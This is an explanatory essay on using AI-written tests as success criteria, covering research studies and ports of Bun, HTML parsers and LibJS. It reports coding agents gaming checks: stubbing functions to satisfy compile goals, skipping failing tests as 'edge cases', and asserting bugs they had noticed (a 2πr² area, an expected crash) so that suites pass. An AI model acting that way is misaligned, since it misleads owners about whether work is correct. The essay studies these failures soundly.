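Human readers can easily miss an incomplete rule. In another of Lahiri's examples, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but a program that always returned an empty result would satisfy it. The corrected rule also requires every shared element to appear in the result. But both measurements need examples with known answers, and if the model also supplies those, they can contain the same misreading of the request, which would then go undetected.

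### Turning bug reports into failing tests

A test inferred from a bug report should reproduce the bug. Two benchmarks from 2024, SWT-Bench and TDD-Bench Verified, measure how well models write such tests. The model reads an issue from a real project and writes tests that must fail on the faulty code and pass once the developers' fix is in place. During real work the fix doesn't exist yet, so an agent can check only that its test fails on the faulty code.

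A test can pass both halves of this check and still reject correct patches, because the developers' fix is only one of many possible correct programs. In the study by Lu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol's test for the Caddy web server met both conditions but rejected a patch that passes the official tests. Across the study, the model's test suites caught about 89% of the wrong patches but also rejected about half of the correct ones.

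Suppose that a suite with these rates decides which patches to accept, and that 70 of every 100 patches from an agent are correct. The suite would accept about 35 correct patches and 3 or 4 wrong ones. Roughly nine in ten accepted patches would be correct, up from seven in ten without the suite, but the suite would reject half of the correct patches. The results may be worse if the agent codes against the suite, because when a correct patch fails, the agent can keep editing it until it meets a requirement that nobody asked for.

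### When the tests only help the agent

Agents also write tests only for their own use, and studies of these tests are not evidence about success criteria. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* examined 5,000 runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. In 3,000 of these runs, six models used a standard prompt that briefly recommended testing edge cases. Writing tests more often did not mean solving more tasks in these runs. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of tasks and wrote new test files in 2.4%, while MiniMax M2 solved 61.0% and wrote them in 98.6%.

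For the other 2,000 runs, the researchers told two models to write new test files and two others not to.

| Model | Instruction | Solved before | Solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

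None of the differences in solved tasks was statistically significant. Kimi K2 Thinking read about half as many tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, when it wrote fewer tests. The tests may still have helped it, since the confidence interval for its change in success rate runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, and the researchers say their comparison does not establish equal effectiveness. Each model also attempted each task only once per prompt, and agents that wrote no test files could still run the project's existing tests or try out the code in other ways.

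The study can't show whether inferred tests would make a good success criterion, because the benchmark's own tests determined which tasks counted as solved. If the agent wrote a wrong test, it could waste the agent's time or mislead it, but could not get a bad patch accepted. Many of the agent's test files would not have worked as a criterion anyway. On tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 solved, its test files contained an average of 20 statements that print a value and only 5 that check one. Printing a value doesn't test it unless someone, here the agent, reads it and judges whether it is right.

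A developer at Thoughtworks tested whether agents should follow the test-driven routine of writing one failing test at a time. The experiment covered three small tasks in five batches, each with two solutions that followed the routine and two that did not. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the programs, and Claude Opus 4.8 ranked them without being told which ones had followed the routine. The routine brought no clear gain in quality, and the solutions written without it ranked higher more often. It also used far more tokens, about 3 times as many on the medium task and 8.5 times as many on the small one. Many of these tokens came from rereading the same conversation at every step, which providers usually bill at a lower rate, so the difference in cost was probably smaller.

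The sample is too small to support a conclusion, especially since three of the five batches reused the same two solutions produced without the routine. In one failure, the program had to produce a report with a total row, and a solution that followed the routine added the number of employees to the dollar amounts. The agent's own test checked for that wrong total. If the test later became a success criterion, the corrected program would fail it, and the next agent would have a reason to restore the bug. Other tests in the trial got their "expected" answers by running the program's own code, so they could hardly fail.

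These failures suggest letting the agent correct its tests as it learns more about the task. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TDD-Agent*, tested this on 455 Python functions that they had removed from eight real projects. The agent reads the surrounding code, writes tests for the missing function and then writes the function. After each test run it may change the code, the tests or both, for up to ten rounds. The project's own tests stay hidden and decide whether the function is correct. The researchers compared this with simpler versions of the same agent:

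| Version | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the code once, no tests | 68.35% | 73.63% | 52.97% |
| Revise the code, no tests | 72.09% | 81.53% | 54.06% |
| Write tests, then revise only the code | 70.11% | 79.56% | 57.36% |
| Write tests, then revise both | 78.24% | 90.77% | 59.34% |

Revising both the code and the tests gave the best result with every model. With GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, freezing the agent's first tests was slightly worse than having no tests at all. A likely reason is that some of the frozen tests were wrong and the agent changed its code to fit them. In a separate experiment on LiveCodeBench, asking for test cases before the code added only 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points by itself.

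An agent that can edit its tests can also make them agree with a wrong program. Yu and colleagues found that in most of the failed tasks, the final code passed the agent's own tests but failed the hidden ones. In only 3 to 8% of the failures did the agent break correct code to satisfy a bad test or drop a good test to suit bad code. More often, it wrote both the tests and the code from the same incomplete understanding of the task. The instructions may have contributed, because they told the agent to focus on normal usage instead of obscure edge cases, and a $100 order is such an edge case.

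This result is consistent with the advice to lock hand-written tests. When the owner has decided that a $100 order is charged full price, the test records that decision, and an agent that changes the test is overruling the owner. When the agent has only guessed the rule, locking the test treats the guess as if the owner had approved it. If the existing checkout code rounds half-cents up everywhere else, an agent whose test expects $90.04 for the $100.05 order has good reason to correct the test. The code doesn't show whether a $100 order gets the discount, so the agent should ask the owner. Once the owner answers, that test can be locked like any hand-written one.

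## Inferring the tests from code that already exists

Tests can be inferred from existing code, without a request or specification, by running the code, recording what it does and treating the record as correct. For example, if nobody remembers how a shop rounds half-cents, someone can run the old checkout code on an order that ends in half a cent and use the result as the expected value. This takes the code's owner almost no time, but if the code has a bug, the tests will treat the wrong result as correct.

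### Recording what a program does

Programmers call a test that records what existing code does a characterization test. The blog post *empirical characterization testing* (2025) quotes a recipe for writing one by the programmer Michael Feathers. The tester runs a piece of the code in a test, writes an assertion that is sure to fail, reads the actual behaviour from the failure message, changes the test to expect that behaviour, and repeats.

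Suppose the shop's discount code contains ">=" where the owner wanted ">", so an order of exactly $100 wrongly gets the discount. The author writes a test that expects $0 for a $100 order. It fails with "expected 0, got 90", the author replaces the 0 with 90, and the test passes. The deliberate failure shows that the test can fail, but nothing in the procedure checks whether $90 is right.

For old systems this is often what people want. In his book on legacy code, Feathers argues that what such a system does nearly always matters more than what it was supposed to do (excerpted in *quote characterization tests*, 2016). When an agent refactors code (changes its structure but not its behaviour) or ports it to another language, the goal is by definition to keep the present behaviour. If the shop has charged $90 for $100 orders for years, a port that charges $100 makes a change nobody requested,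 and the owner can decide about the boundary separately. Feathers (2002) called a set of tests with this purpose a "test covering", which holds behaviour fixed so that a programmer can make one change at a time. *What's the difference between Regression Tests, Characterization Tests, and Approval Tests?*, on the website Understand Legacy Code, gives "golden master" and "snapshot" as other names for the technique.

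Recorded tests are much less useful when the task is to add new behaviour. Before the discount existed, a $200 order cost $200, so a correct discount has to break any recorded test that checks for that price. The criterion can include only the tests of behaviour that should stay the same, such as the price of the $50 order, and someone has to separate those from the rest.

Inferred tests can do harm when the code is new or faulty. If an agent wrote the discount an hour ago, no customer relies on it yet, and recording its output turns its mistakes into requirements. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* lists possible outcomes of such tests, including continuing to miss a bug and flagging a fix as a new failure. The $90 test can do both, because it passes on the wrong program and will fail once the program is corrected.

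### When a model reads faulty code

A recording tool copies every bug it encounters. A model that writes tests from code could do better, because it also sees names and comments and may work out what the programmer meant. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, measured how often it does. They took 318 Java methods with known bugs from Defects4J, had 11 models write tests after seeing either the faulty or the fixed version, and ran every test on both versions. Applied to the discount, there are four possible outcomes:

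| Test | Faulty code (">=") | Fixed code (">") | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 order costs $180 | Passes | Passes | Unaffected by the bug |
| $100 order costs $90 | Passes | Fails | Misguided |
| $100 order costs $100 | Fails | Passes | Effective |
| $200 order costs $170 | Fails | Fails | Wrong either way |

When the models saw the faulty code, 3.84% of their tests were misguided and 2.98% were effective. When they saw the fixed code, 0.46% were misguided and 8.51% were effective. These percentages are small because most inputs don't reach the bug. Of the tests written from faulty code that could distinguish the two versions, more enforced the buggy behavior than exposed it.

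One of the methods compares two pieces of text. Its faulty version treated "abc" as different from the same three letters stored in another type of object, and the model wrote a test requiring them to be different. Models built for step-by-step reasoning wrote misguided tests more often than the others (4.61% of tests, compared with 2.94%). Zhao and colleagues also found that the models that wrote the most effective tests from fixed code tended to write misguided tests most often from faulty code, possibly because they follow the code closely, including its errors.

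The effect is also visible in the probabilities that models assign to tests. For a test *T* of *n* tokens and the code *C* shown to the model, the researchers computed the average log-probability per token:

S(*T*, *C*) = (1/*n*) Σ log P(*tᵢ* | *C*, *t₁*, …, *tᵢ₋₁*)

With DeepSeek-V3 as the scorer, misguided tests averaged −1.21 when the model was given the faulty code and −1.31 when it was given the fixed code. The difference of 0.10 means that each token of a misguided test was, on average, about a tenth more probable with the faulty code. Effective tests were more probable with the fixed code.

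An earlier study, *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), separated the influence of the code from that of the task description. On three collections of programming exercises, about 72% of the tests that models wrote from the description alone were correct, on average. Adding correct code raised this to 73.9%, and adding incorrect code lowered it to 47.1%. On real projects, tests written from correct code found 13.5% of the bugs, and tests written from incorrect code found 7.1%. That comparison covers only 41 tasks, chosen because the models had written at least some correct tests for them.

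Huang and colleagues conclude that models are better suited to protecting mature code than to testing code early in its development, when they may "bake in" its errors. Zhao and colleagues object to one of the study's measures, which counted every test that passed on incorrect code as evidence that the code had misled the model. In their data, about 94% of these tests also passed on the fixed code. The objection doesn't affect the accuracy or bug-detection figures. The 2024 study's models are now several generations old, and Zhao and colleagues used models from 2025.

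In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) simulated a user who asks a coding assistant for a program and then, in the same conversation, for its tests. They kept only programs with fairly subtle faults, which failed at most half of the exercise's reference tests. Tests written after the faulty program detected about 14% of the faults, while tests that the same models wrote in a fresh conversation, from the task description alone, detected about 25%.

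Line coverage was mostly above 95% either way, so it doesn't explain the gap. Tests written from the description often reached the faulty behaviour less frequently than tests written with the code in view, yet they detected more faults. The latter were more likely to reach the fault but check for the wrong answer. Asking the model to reason first or to check its own tests afterwards did not close the gap. When the code was visible, adding the description raised detection by only 1.9 percentage points on average.

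Zhao and colleagues tested a remedy in which the model first writes a short description of what the method is meant to do, then writes the tests from that description without seeing the method's body. The share of misguided tests fell from 3.84% to 2.69%, and the share of effective ones rose from 2.98% to 4.50%. There was almost no improvement when the code stayed in the prompt with the description. Models exposed the bug in an average of 45 methods when they could read the faulty code, 55 when they saw only the method's name, its parameters and the surrounding class, and 73 when they were also given the description.

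A description that a model derives from faulty code can still contain the fault. If the discount code uses ">=", the model may well describe the rule as "orders of $100 or more", and hiding the code afterwards won't correct that. The text example worked because nearly everyone agrees on what makes two texts equal. One shop's discount threshold isn't general knowledge, so the original request, if there is one, is the better source.

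### Replacing the human tests in 240 projects

The studies above mostly concern single functions and models that answer a prompt, whereas Pasternak and colleagues tested full coding agents. They collected 240 open-source projects of up to 10,000 lines with passing human-written tests, 80 each in Python, C++ and Rust. They renamed parts of the code and deleted most documentation to make it harder for the agents to recall the original tests. Then they removed those tests and asked three agents to write new ones: Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Cursor with Grok 4.6. The agents could run their tests but not change the production code. They had to continue until the whole suite passed, so every test had to agree with the existing code.

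| Mean result | Claude Code | Cursor | Codex | Human tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation score, all projects | 81.8% | 77.6% | 72.4% | 62.5% |
| Small projects (up to 1,000 lines) | 86.3% | 85.2% | 83.7% | 67.4% |
| Medium projects (1,000–5,000) | 81.7% | 78.6% | 73.1% | 61.6% |
| Large projects (5,000–10,000) | 75.2% | 64.7% | 54.6% | 56.6% |
| Lines covered per test | 2.2 | 3.7 | 11.6 | 8.5 |
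| Vacuous-test rate | 13.5% | 12.3% | 8.1% | 10.7% |

On average, each agent's suites caught more of the inserted bugs than the human suites, but the lead was smaller on larger projects. Codex's score was 29 percentage points lower on large projects than on small ones, while the human score was 11 points lower, so the two were about level on large projects. All three agents also did worse in C++ than in Python. Even the large projects in the study are small by commercial standards, and the researchers caution that company test suites are often more mature than the human ones they measured.

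Part of the agents' advantage came from quantity. On small projects, Claude Code wrote an average of 152 tests, compared with 37 in the human suites. Its tests covered 2.2 lines each, so it needed many of them to reach its high total. Codex was the only agent that covered more lines per test than people did. Extra tests took the agents only computing time, an average of 2 minutes per project for Codex and 20 for Claude Code, but anyone who wants to check the expected results has to read every test.

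The vacuous-test rate is the share of tests that would pass even if the program did nothing. To measure it, the researchers replaced the body of every function with a stub, which does no work and may return an empty or default value, and ran the tests again. If *A* is the set of tests that pass on the real code and *S* the subset that then fail, hang or crash on the stubs, the rate is

R = |*A* \ *S*| / |*A*|

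A test that only checks that `amount_due(50)` doesn't crash would pass on a stub and count as vacuous. A sensible test that an empty basket costs $0 would also count as vacuous if the stub happened to return zero, so the rate of vacuous tests can overstate the number of useless ones. On average, the agents' rate was almost the same as the human rate, and every agent's rate was lowest in Python.

### High scores and wrong answers

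None of these measures shows whether the expected results are right. Wrong expected results can even raise the mutation score, because the score measures tests against the existing program. For example, three mutants of the faulty discount code might each make one change: ">=" to ">", 100 to 101, or 0.9 to 0. The test that a $200 order costs $180 catches only the last, for a score of 33%. Adding the incorrect test that a $100 order costs $90 raises the score to 100%.

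The wrong test triples the score, but one of the changes it catches as a bug, replacing ">=" with ">", makes the program correct. The right test expects $100 and fails on the existing code, so an agent that has to deliver a passing suite can't keep that test.

Pasternak and colleagues examined records of 675 further runs by Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, three on each of 225 projects, to see how weak test suites arise. They found evidence in 75 runs (11.1%) that the agent had kept a faulty oracle. In 103 (15.3%), it had left relevant code unread or knowingly dropped something it should have tested. In 376 (55.7%), coverage was not measured, so the agent had information on whether its tests passed but not on which code they missed.

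One of the faulty oracles concerned a geometry library that computes the area of a circle as 2π*r*² instead of π*r*². The agent noticed the mistake and recorded it in its notes. Its final suite still requires an area of 8π for a circle of radius 2, where the right answer is 4π, and all 104 tests pass. The instructions contributed, since the agent had to deliver a passing suite and could not change the production code. But it could have left the assertion out or told the user about the bug.

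In another run, the agent began with a good test for a function that calculates the depth of a river. The test expected a message reporting which inputs were missing, but the program crashed when it tried to subtract one missing value from another. The agent then rewrote the test to expect the crash, so the test will fail if a developer later repairs the error message.

The 11.1% figure may well be too low, because the researchers needed visible evidence, such as a note or a changed assertion. An agent that copies a mistake without noticing it may leave neither. All the records also come from a single agent and model.

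The researchers then wrote a prompt to address these failures. They told the agent to list all source files before choosing what to test, to derive expected values from a stated rule or an independent calculation, never to change an expected value only to match the program's output, and to measure coverage once the tests pass. On 41 projects, line coverage rose from 92.2% to 96.4% and mutation score from 70.0% to 73.6%. The instruction about changing expected values matters most for a success criterion, but the published measures can't show whether it worked, because each can improve while the expected values stay wrong.

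### Test generation at Meta

Meta has used inferred tests on a large scale, mostly to protect code that is already in service. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ACH that starts from a written concern, in this case past privacy faults. A model inserts a similar fault into a class, and ACH keeps the fault only if the existing tests miss it. ACH then prompts a model to judge whether the altered class behaves differently, and prompts it again to write a test that passes on the current class and fails on the altered one. This last prompt describes the current class as correct, so the test can treat an existing bug as correct.

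The system produced 571 tests from 10,795 classes in Meta's Android apps and devices. Almost half of them (277) added no line coverage, so a tool that selected tests only by coverage would have discarded them, even though each caught a fault that no earlier test caught.

Engineers then reviewed 191 of the tests as they would any other code change and accepted 140, or 73%. Messenger's engineers accepted 90 of 100 and WhatsApp's 50 of 91, a difference that Foster and colleagues think may reflect team culture. The reviewers judged only 36% of the tests to be possibly or definitely related to privacy. They often accepted the others for covering non-trivial code or an awkward special case, and tended to reject tests that covered trivial code or were written in an unsuitable style. The reasons they gave for rejection do not include wrong expected results. The acceptance rate therefore measures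 whether engineers found the tests worth keeping, not whether the recorded behaviour was right.

A later system at Meta uses the old behaviour to flag possible bugs in new code changes. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes hardening tests from catching tests. Hardening tests pass when the model writes them and guard against future mistakes. Catching tests target a newly proposed change and are meant to pass on the code before it and fail on the code after it. The failure may reveal a bug, or it may only show that the change did what its author intended.

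One version of the system treats the proposed change as a mutant and looks for a test that exposes the difference. The other has a model infer the purpose of the change from its title, summary and code, list ways it could go wrong, and build a mutant for each. The first version found a failing test for 4.0% of changes and the second for 7.9%. Most code changes are harmless, so most of these failures are false alarms. Rule-based and model-based filters reduced the number of failures that people had to review by about 70%.

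The team contacted engineers about 41 failures and asked whether each change in behaviour was intended. Eight were real bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures in production. Engineers said dismissing a false alarm took only a few minutes. Becker and colleagues ran the system only on changes that another tool had rated as risky, so the yield on ordinary changes would probably be lower.

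Suppose the shop's existing code correctly charges full price for a $100 order, and an agent's edit changes ">" to ">=". A test derived from the old code fails, and the owner is asked, "An order of $100 now costs $90. Is that intended?" This works even if the old program is wrong, as long as the owner answers before anyone changes the code or the test.

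## Reusing a test suite that already covers the wanted behaviour

A team that moves a program to another language, or builds a new program for an old standard, usually wants behaviour that other developers have already tested. It can reuse their tests as the success criterion, so nobody has to write expected results for the task or trust a model to infer them. However, the tests won't catch errors in behaviour that the earlier developers forgot to test.

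Conformance suites are the best kind to reuse. Willison (2026), in *12 posts tagged “conformance-suites”*, defines them as suites for checking different implementations of the same protocol or standard. An ordinary project's suite can do the same job if its tests use only the program's inputs and outputs. Agents can sometimes find a suitable suite themselves. When Drew Breunig, who wrote whenwords, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to build an emulator of an old Nintendo processor, the model apparently found and used 15-year-old tests for that chip.

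A standard's test suite may not cover the side of the standard that the agent is implementing. Open Responses, a proposed common interface for hosted language models, came with tests for servers but none for the client programs that call them, so an agent building a client would need other tests.

### From an old suite to a finished port

Suppose the shop moves its checkout from Python to Rust. The first step is to see how each old test interacts with the program. A test that calls the Python function `amount_due` directly cannot run against the Rust version, but a test that sends an order to the checkout's web address and reads the price in the reply works with both, because it uses only what the two versions have in common.

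Next, someone runs the suite on the old program, preferably several times, and records how many tests pass, fail and don't run. Some tests may already fail on the old program, and others may fail only occasionally, perhaps because they depend on the time of day. Without this baseline, an agent could spend hours on a failure that the port didn't cause.

The baseline also shows when tests are missing. If 400 tests ran on the old checkout and only 380 on the new one, "all tests passed" is true but misleading. Someone has to confirm that every test runs before the agent starts and after it finishes.

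The agent then runs the suite on the new program, picks a failing test or a group of related ones, fixes the code and repeats. Once every test passes, the new program behaves correctly on the suite's inputs, at least in the respects the tests check.

The last step is to look for mistakes that the suite doesn't catch. Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of random or malformed inputs and watching for crashes and endless loops. It needs no expected results, but it can't detect a wrong price. To find wrong prices, the new checkout can be compared with the old one by giving both the same 10,000 random orders. Every difference in the amount due needs an explanation. The old program is the oracle, so the comparison won't reveal a bug that both versions share.

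### Bun's move from Zig to Rust

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. It also installs packages, bundles code and runs tests, and it has over 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner began writing it in 2021 in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. In May 2026 he had coding agents port it to Rust, which he describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). He isn't a neutral source, because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 for the port.

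Sumner chose to port Bun to Rust because of a long series of memory bugs, in which Bun used memory it had already released, released it twice or never released it. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig code, not counting comments, and he estimates that porting it by hand would have taken three engineers about a year. His agents could check their work with the existing test suite because its tests are TypeScript programs that Bun runs, so they don't depend on the language Bun is written in.

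Sumner asked for a close translation that kept Bun's architecture, leaving improvements for later. He spent about three hours discussing with the model how to translate patterns in the Zig code into Rust, and the model saved the results as a guide. After a trial on three of the 1,448 Zig files, he ran up to 64 copies of Claude in parallel. For each piece of work, one copy wrote the code, at least two others looked for faults in it, and another made the corrections.

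The first full translation did not compile, and one reorganisation of the code led to about 16,000 compiler errors. When the agents were told to get every part to compile, they began replacing functions that had errors with stubs, which satisfied the instruction without producing a working program. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and within a few hours the agents had stopped doing both.

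The tests then became the criterion. The agents first ran them in batches of about 100 files, and later used servers that run the whole suite on each operating system. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. A day and a half later, all the tests passed on Linux. Before merging the port, Sumner checked by hand that the tests were running and not being skipped. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test.

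| Platform | Test files | Tests | Assertions executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 4,174 | 60,624 | 1,386,826 |
| macOS | 4,175 | 58,850 | 1,259,953 |
| Windows | 4,173 | 57,337 | 1,007,544 |

Sumner doesn't publish the same counts for the Zig version, which would let outsiders confirm that nothing went missing.

One test failed because the Rust version could handle an input that the old program couldn't. The test gave Bun a configuration file with 25,000 nested tables and required an error message instead of a crash. The Rust version needed less memory for each level of nesting, so it read the file without an error. This was a false rejection, because the required error reflected a limit of the old program. The team must have changed either the test or the program to reach a full pass, but Sumner doesn't say which.

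The port took 11 days from start to merge, and the tokens would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto called that an incredible deal and said the model works best on focused tasks with a clear measure of success. Gergely Orosz, in *The Pulse*, thinks others could repeat the port, but only with a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite, and a willingness to pay for tokens without knowing how well the port will work.

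### What a million assertions missed

By July, the team knew of 19 regressions and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently.

One of them involved assertions, which are checks that programmers leave in the code. In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program always evaluates the expression passed to it. Rust leaves `debug_assert!` out of release builds, the optimised versions that users install. In one place in Bun, the expression inside the assertion also registered a file with the part of the development server that updates a page in the browser after the programmer edits the code. The Rust release builds skipped that registration, which broke live updates for some projects that use React, a library for building web pages.

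The error didn't occur in debug builds, which developers use while working on Bun, so tests run on those builds couldn't have found it. A test on a release build would have found it only by recreating a situation where a React project serves its pages in a certain way and an edit makes one of its files out of date. Sumner doesn't explain why the suite missed the error, but the lack of such a test would account for it.

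The second regression was in the list where Bun stores long file names. When the list was full, the Zig version added space in blocks of 2,048 names. In the Rust version, an agent had set the block size to 64, with a comment marking it as a placeholder until a later phase supplied the right value. No later phase corrected it, so the maximum fell from 8.4 million names to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded.

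Only a test with more than 270,000 file names would have revealed the new, lower limit, and few people would write one that large without a specific reason. A text search for words such as "stand-in" might have found the problem in seconds. The lower limit also exposed an old bug that the agents had copied from the Zig code, which let the program reach one position past the end of a list. On macOS and Linux, the Zig version would have overwritten other memory, while the Rust version stopped with an error.

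Comparing the two versions' outputs would probably have revealed a third regression. UTF-16 stores text in pairs of bytes. When a file began with the UTF-16 marker and an odd number of bytes followed, the Zig version ignored the last byte and the Rust version crashed. If a tool had generated files with that marker and a random length, about half would have had an odd number of bytes, so ten generated files would have had a 99.9% chance of exposing the crash.

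Sumner describes reviewers comparing the two versions' source code, but doesn't mention any systematic comparison of their outputs. After the merge, the team began round-the-clock fuzzing of all of Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files. By July the fuzzer had run them 100 billion times, which led to about 15 proposed fixes.

### Kelley's objections

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, replied a day after Sumner's article appeared. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026), he says the case for merging a million unreviewed lines was that the tests would catch any mistakes. He sees a contradiction, because the same tests had failed to catch the many bugs that made Sumner want to leave Zig, and he asks why they should be good enough for the new code.

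Sumner's figures partly support this. The Rust version had already fixed 128 bugs that people could reproduce in the last Zig release, so the old suite had many gaps. Those gaps could also let through mistakes in the port, and 19 got through. That number may grow, since it includes only regressions that people had noticed by July, before the first stable release.

But the tests for a port only have to show where the new program differs from the old one, which is less than Kelley's question implies. A bug that both versions share is not a failure of the port. Sumner also didn't rely on the tests alone. He lists the agent reviewers and the correction of faulty instructions alongside the suite, and says he read a lot of the code himself, with the Zig and Rust versions side by side.

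*The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) describes a function whose first Rust version compiled but released memory that a C library still needed. The review process caught the error before it could do damage. The port is therefore "unreviewed" only in the sense that no person read every line. However, copies of one model both wrote and reviewed the code, and they could have the same blind spots. The paper's author openly supports the port and drafted the analysis with two AI models as technical judges.

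Kelley also disputes Sumner's claim that the Bun team had been fuzzing the Zig version continuously. Kelley says the team told him in calls that it wasn't fuzzing anything. Both could be right if the fuzzing began after those calls.

His remaining technical objections concern how much credit Rust deserves. He argues that Zig offers the optimisation that Sumner credits for the speed gains, and that the work to shrink Bun's program file had nothing to do with the port. The reply in defence of Bun concedes that these gains have mixed causes. A participant in the Zig forum's thread *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* adds that the money spent so far hasn't produced a codebase in the usual Rust style, so further costs will follow. Neither point is about whether the new program behaves like the old one, which is all the suite can check.

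Evidence from everyday use has been favourable so far. Anthropic's Claude Code has run on the Rust version of Bun since 17 June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026), in *9 posts tagged “bun”*, confirmed the switch by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code. Bun 1.4, the first stable release of the Rust version, followed on 20 August.

### One HTML suite and three parsers

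HTML parsing is unusually well suited to a conformance suite because nearly every input has one right answer. Many web pages contain mistakes, and the HTML5 standard specifies exactly how a parser should read even those. The html5lib-tests suite collects inputs and their expected outputs in a format that any programming language can use, and browser makers test their parsers with it.

 

Emil Stenström built JustHTML, a parser written in Python, in his spare time over a couple of months. Willison (2025) reports in *JustHTML is a fascinating example of vibe engineering in action* that Stenström connected the suite of about 9,200 tests almost from the start and had agents write the code. Stenström still made the design decisions. He chose the library's interface, and at one point he discarded the code and started again from the structure of an existing Rust parser. He also had an agent build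 a fuzzer, and he used coverage to find and remove code the library didn't need.

The next port took far less time, about four and a half hours. In *I ported JustHTML from Python to JavaScript with Codex CLI and GPT-5.2* (2025), Willison describes giving an agent the Python code and the same suite. He reviewed its plan, asked for a first version that could parse one simple page, and then told it to do the rest. He used eight prompts, and the agent produced 9,000 lines of JavaScript. The tokens would have cost $29.41 at list prices.

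The agent's closing report shows why the counts need checking. Willison's headline figure is 9,200 tests, but the report lists 8,905, of which 8,892 passed and 13 were skipped. All 13 are marked as involving scripts, a plausible reason for a parser to skip them. A reader who saw only "all tests pass" would not know about the skipped tests or the different total.

Skipped tests were a problem in a later port to Swift. *Porting an HTML5 Parser to Swift* describes two days of work by Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5. The first substantial version passed 53% of the tests, and a few hours later the port passed 97.3%. After passing 1,763 of the 1,770 tests for building the page's structure, the agent labelled the last seven "remaining edge cases", skipped them and began adding features. The developer struggled to make the agent return to them, and finally had a second agent delete the code that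 skipped the tests, then restarted the first. The commit that made the full set pass added only 34 lines to the part that builds the page structure.

The parser could still crash after passing the whole test suite. The developer had an agent write a fuzzer, which generated large numbers of malformed pages and found one input that sent the parser into infinite recursion. The input was a table, a list item and another table, parsed as if they were inside a drop-down menu. Each shorter combination the developer tried worked, so a person would have been unlikely to think of this one. He told the agent to write a test that reproduced the crash before fixing it, which added the missing case to the project's own tests.

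The suite didn't measure speed either. The Swift parser took 308 milliseconds on a set of pages that the JavaScript version parsed in 108. The agent cut the Swift parser's time to 97 milliseconds in about 20 rounds of optimisation, rerunning the tests along the way to catch anything it had broken.

### Comparing the port with a trusted program

Andreas Kling made the old program part of the success criterion from the start. Kling, who leads work on the Ladybird web browser, ported part of its JavaScript engine, LibJS, from C++ to Rust in early 2026. This part reads JavaScript code, turns it into a tree representing its structure, then converts the tree into bytecode, the simple instructions the engine executes. In Kling's account, which Willison quotes, the work took about two weeks and hundreds of small prompts to Claude Code and Codex, and produced about 25,000 lines of Rust.

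LibJS already had extensive coverage from test262, the conformance suite for JavaScript. Kling also required both versions to produce byte-for-byte identical syntax trees and bytecode from the same JavaScript file.

This comparison is stricter than a conformance test, which typically checks only what JavaScript code does when it runs. It also helps locate errors, because if the trees match but the bytecode differs, the fault is in the second stage. It works on any JavaScript file, even if nobody has written an expected result for it.

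A port that generated better bytecode would fail an exact comparison even if it ran every program correctly, so this kind of test suits a literal translation but not a redesign. Outputs that contain times or random numbers would also differ between two correct versions, unless someone fixed those values first.

Kling reports no regressions, compared with Bun's 19. His port was much smaller, covered a fairly self-contained part of the engine, and had a person directing each step, so this isn't a fair test of the two methods. But several of Bun's regressions were differences between the old and new programs on inputs that no test contained, and comparing the two programs can find such differences.

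### When the tests need translating

Many projects test their internal functions in the same language as the program, so those tests can't run against a port to another language. An agent can translate the tests too, but then the success criterion may itself contain translation errors. Pasternak and colleagues, whose experiment on writing new tests appeared earlier, also measured test translation. They took 50 C++ projects they had already ported to Rust, gave each of three agents the C++ code, its human-written tests and the Rust code, and asked for the same tests in Rust.

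| Mean result | C++ tests by people | Claude Code | Cursor | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation score | 0.559 | 0.514 | 0.513 | 0.489 |
| Line coverage | 0.747 | 0.651 | 0.638 | 0.612 |
| Edge cases covered | 0.340 | 0.297 | 0.289 | 0.287 |

On average, the translated tests were only slightly weaker than the originals, but the results varied widely between projects. In 55% of projects, the translated tests caught fewer of the inserted bugs than the originals. In the worst case, the mutation score fell by nearly 70% with all three agents. The agents had similar results on most projects, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the task rather than from a particular agent.

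Some of the gap may come from the measurement, since the original tests had to catch bugs in C++ code, while the translated tests had to catch bugs in Rust code. The edge-case figures depend on a language model, which listed the important cases for each project and helped judge which ones the tests covered.

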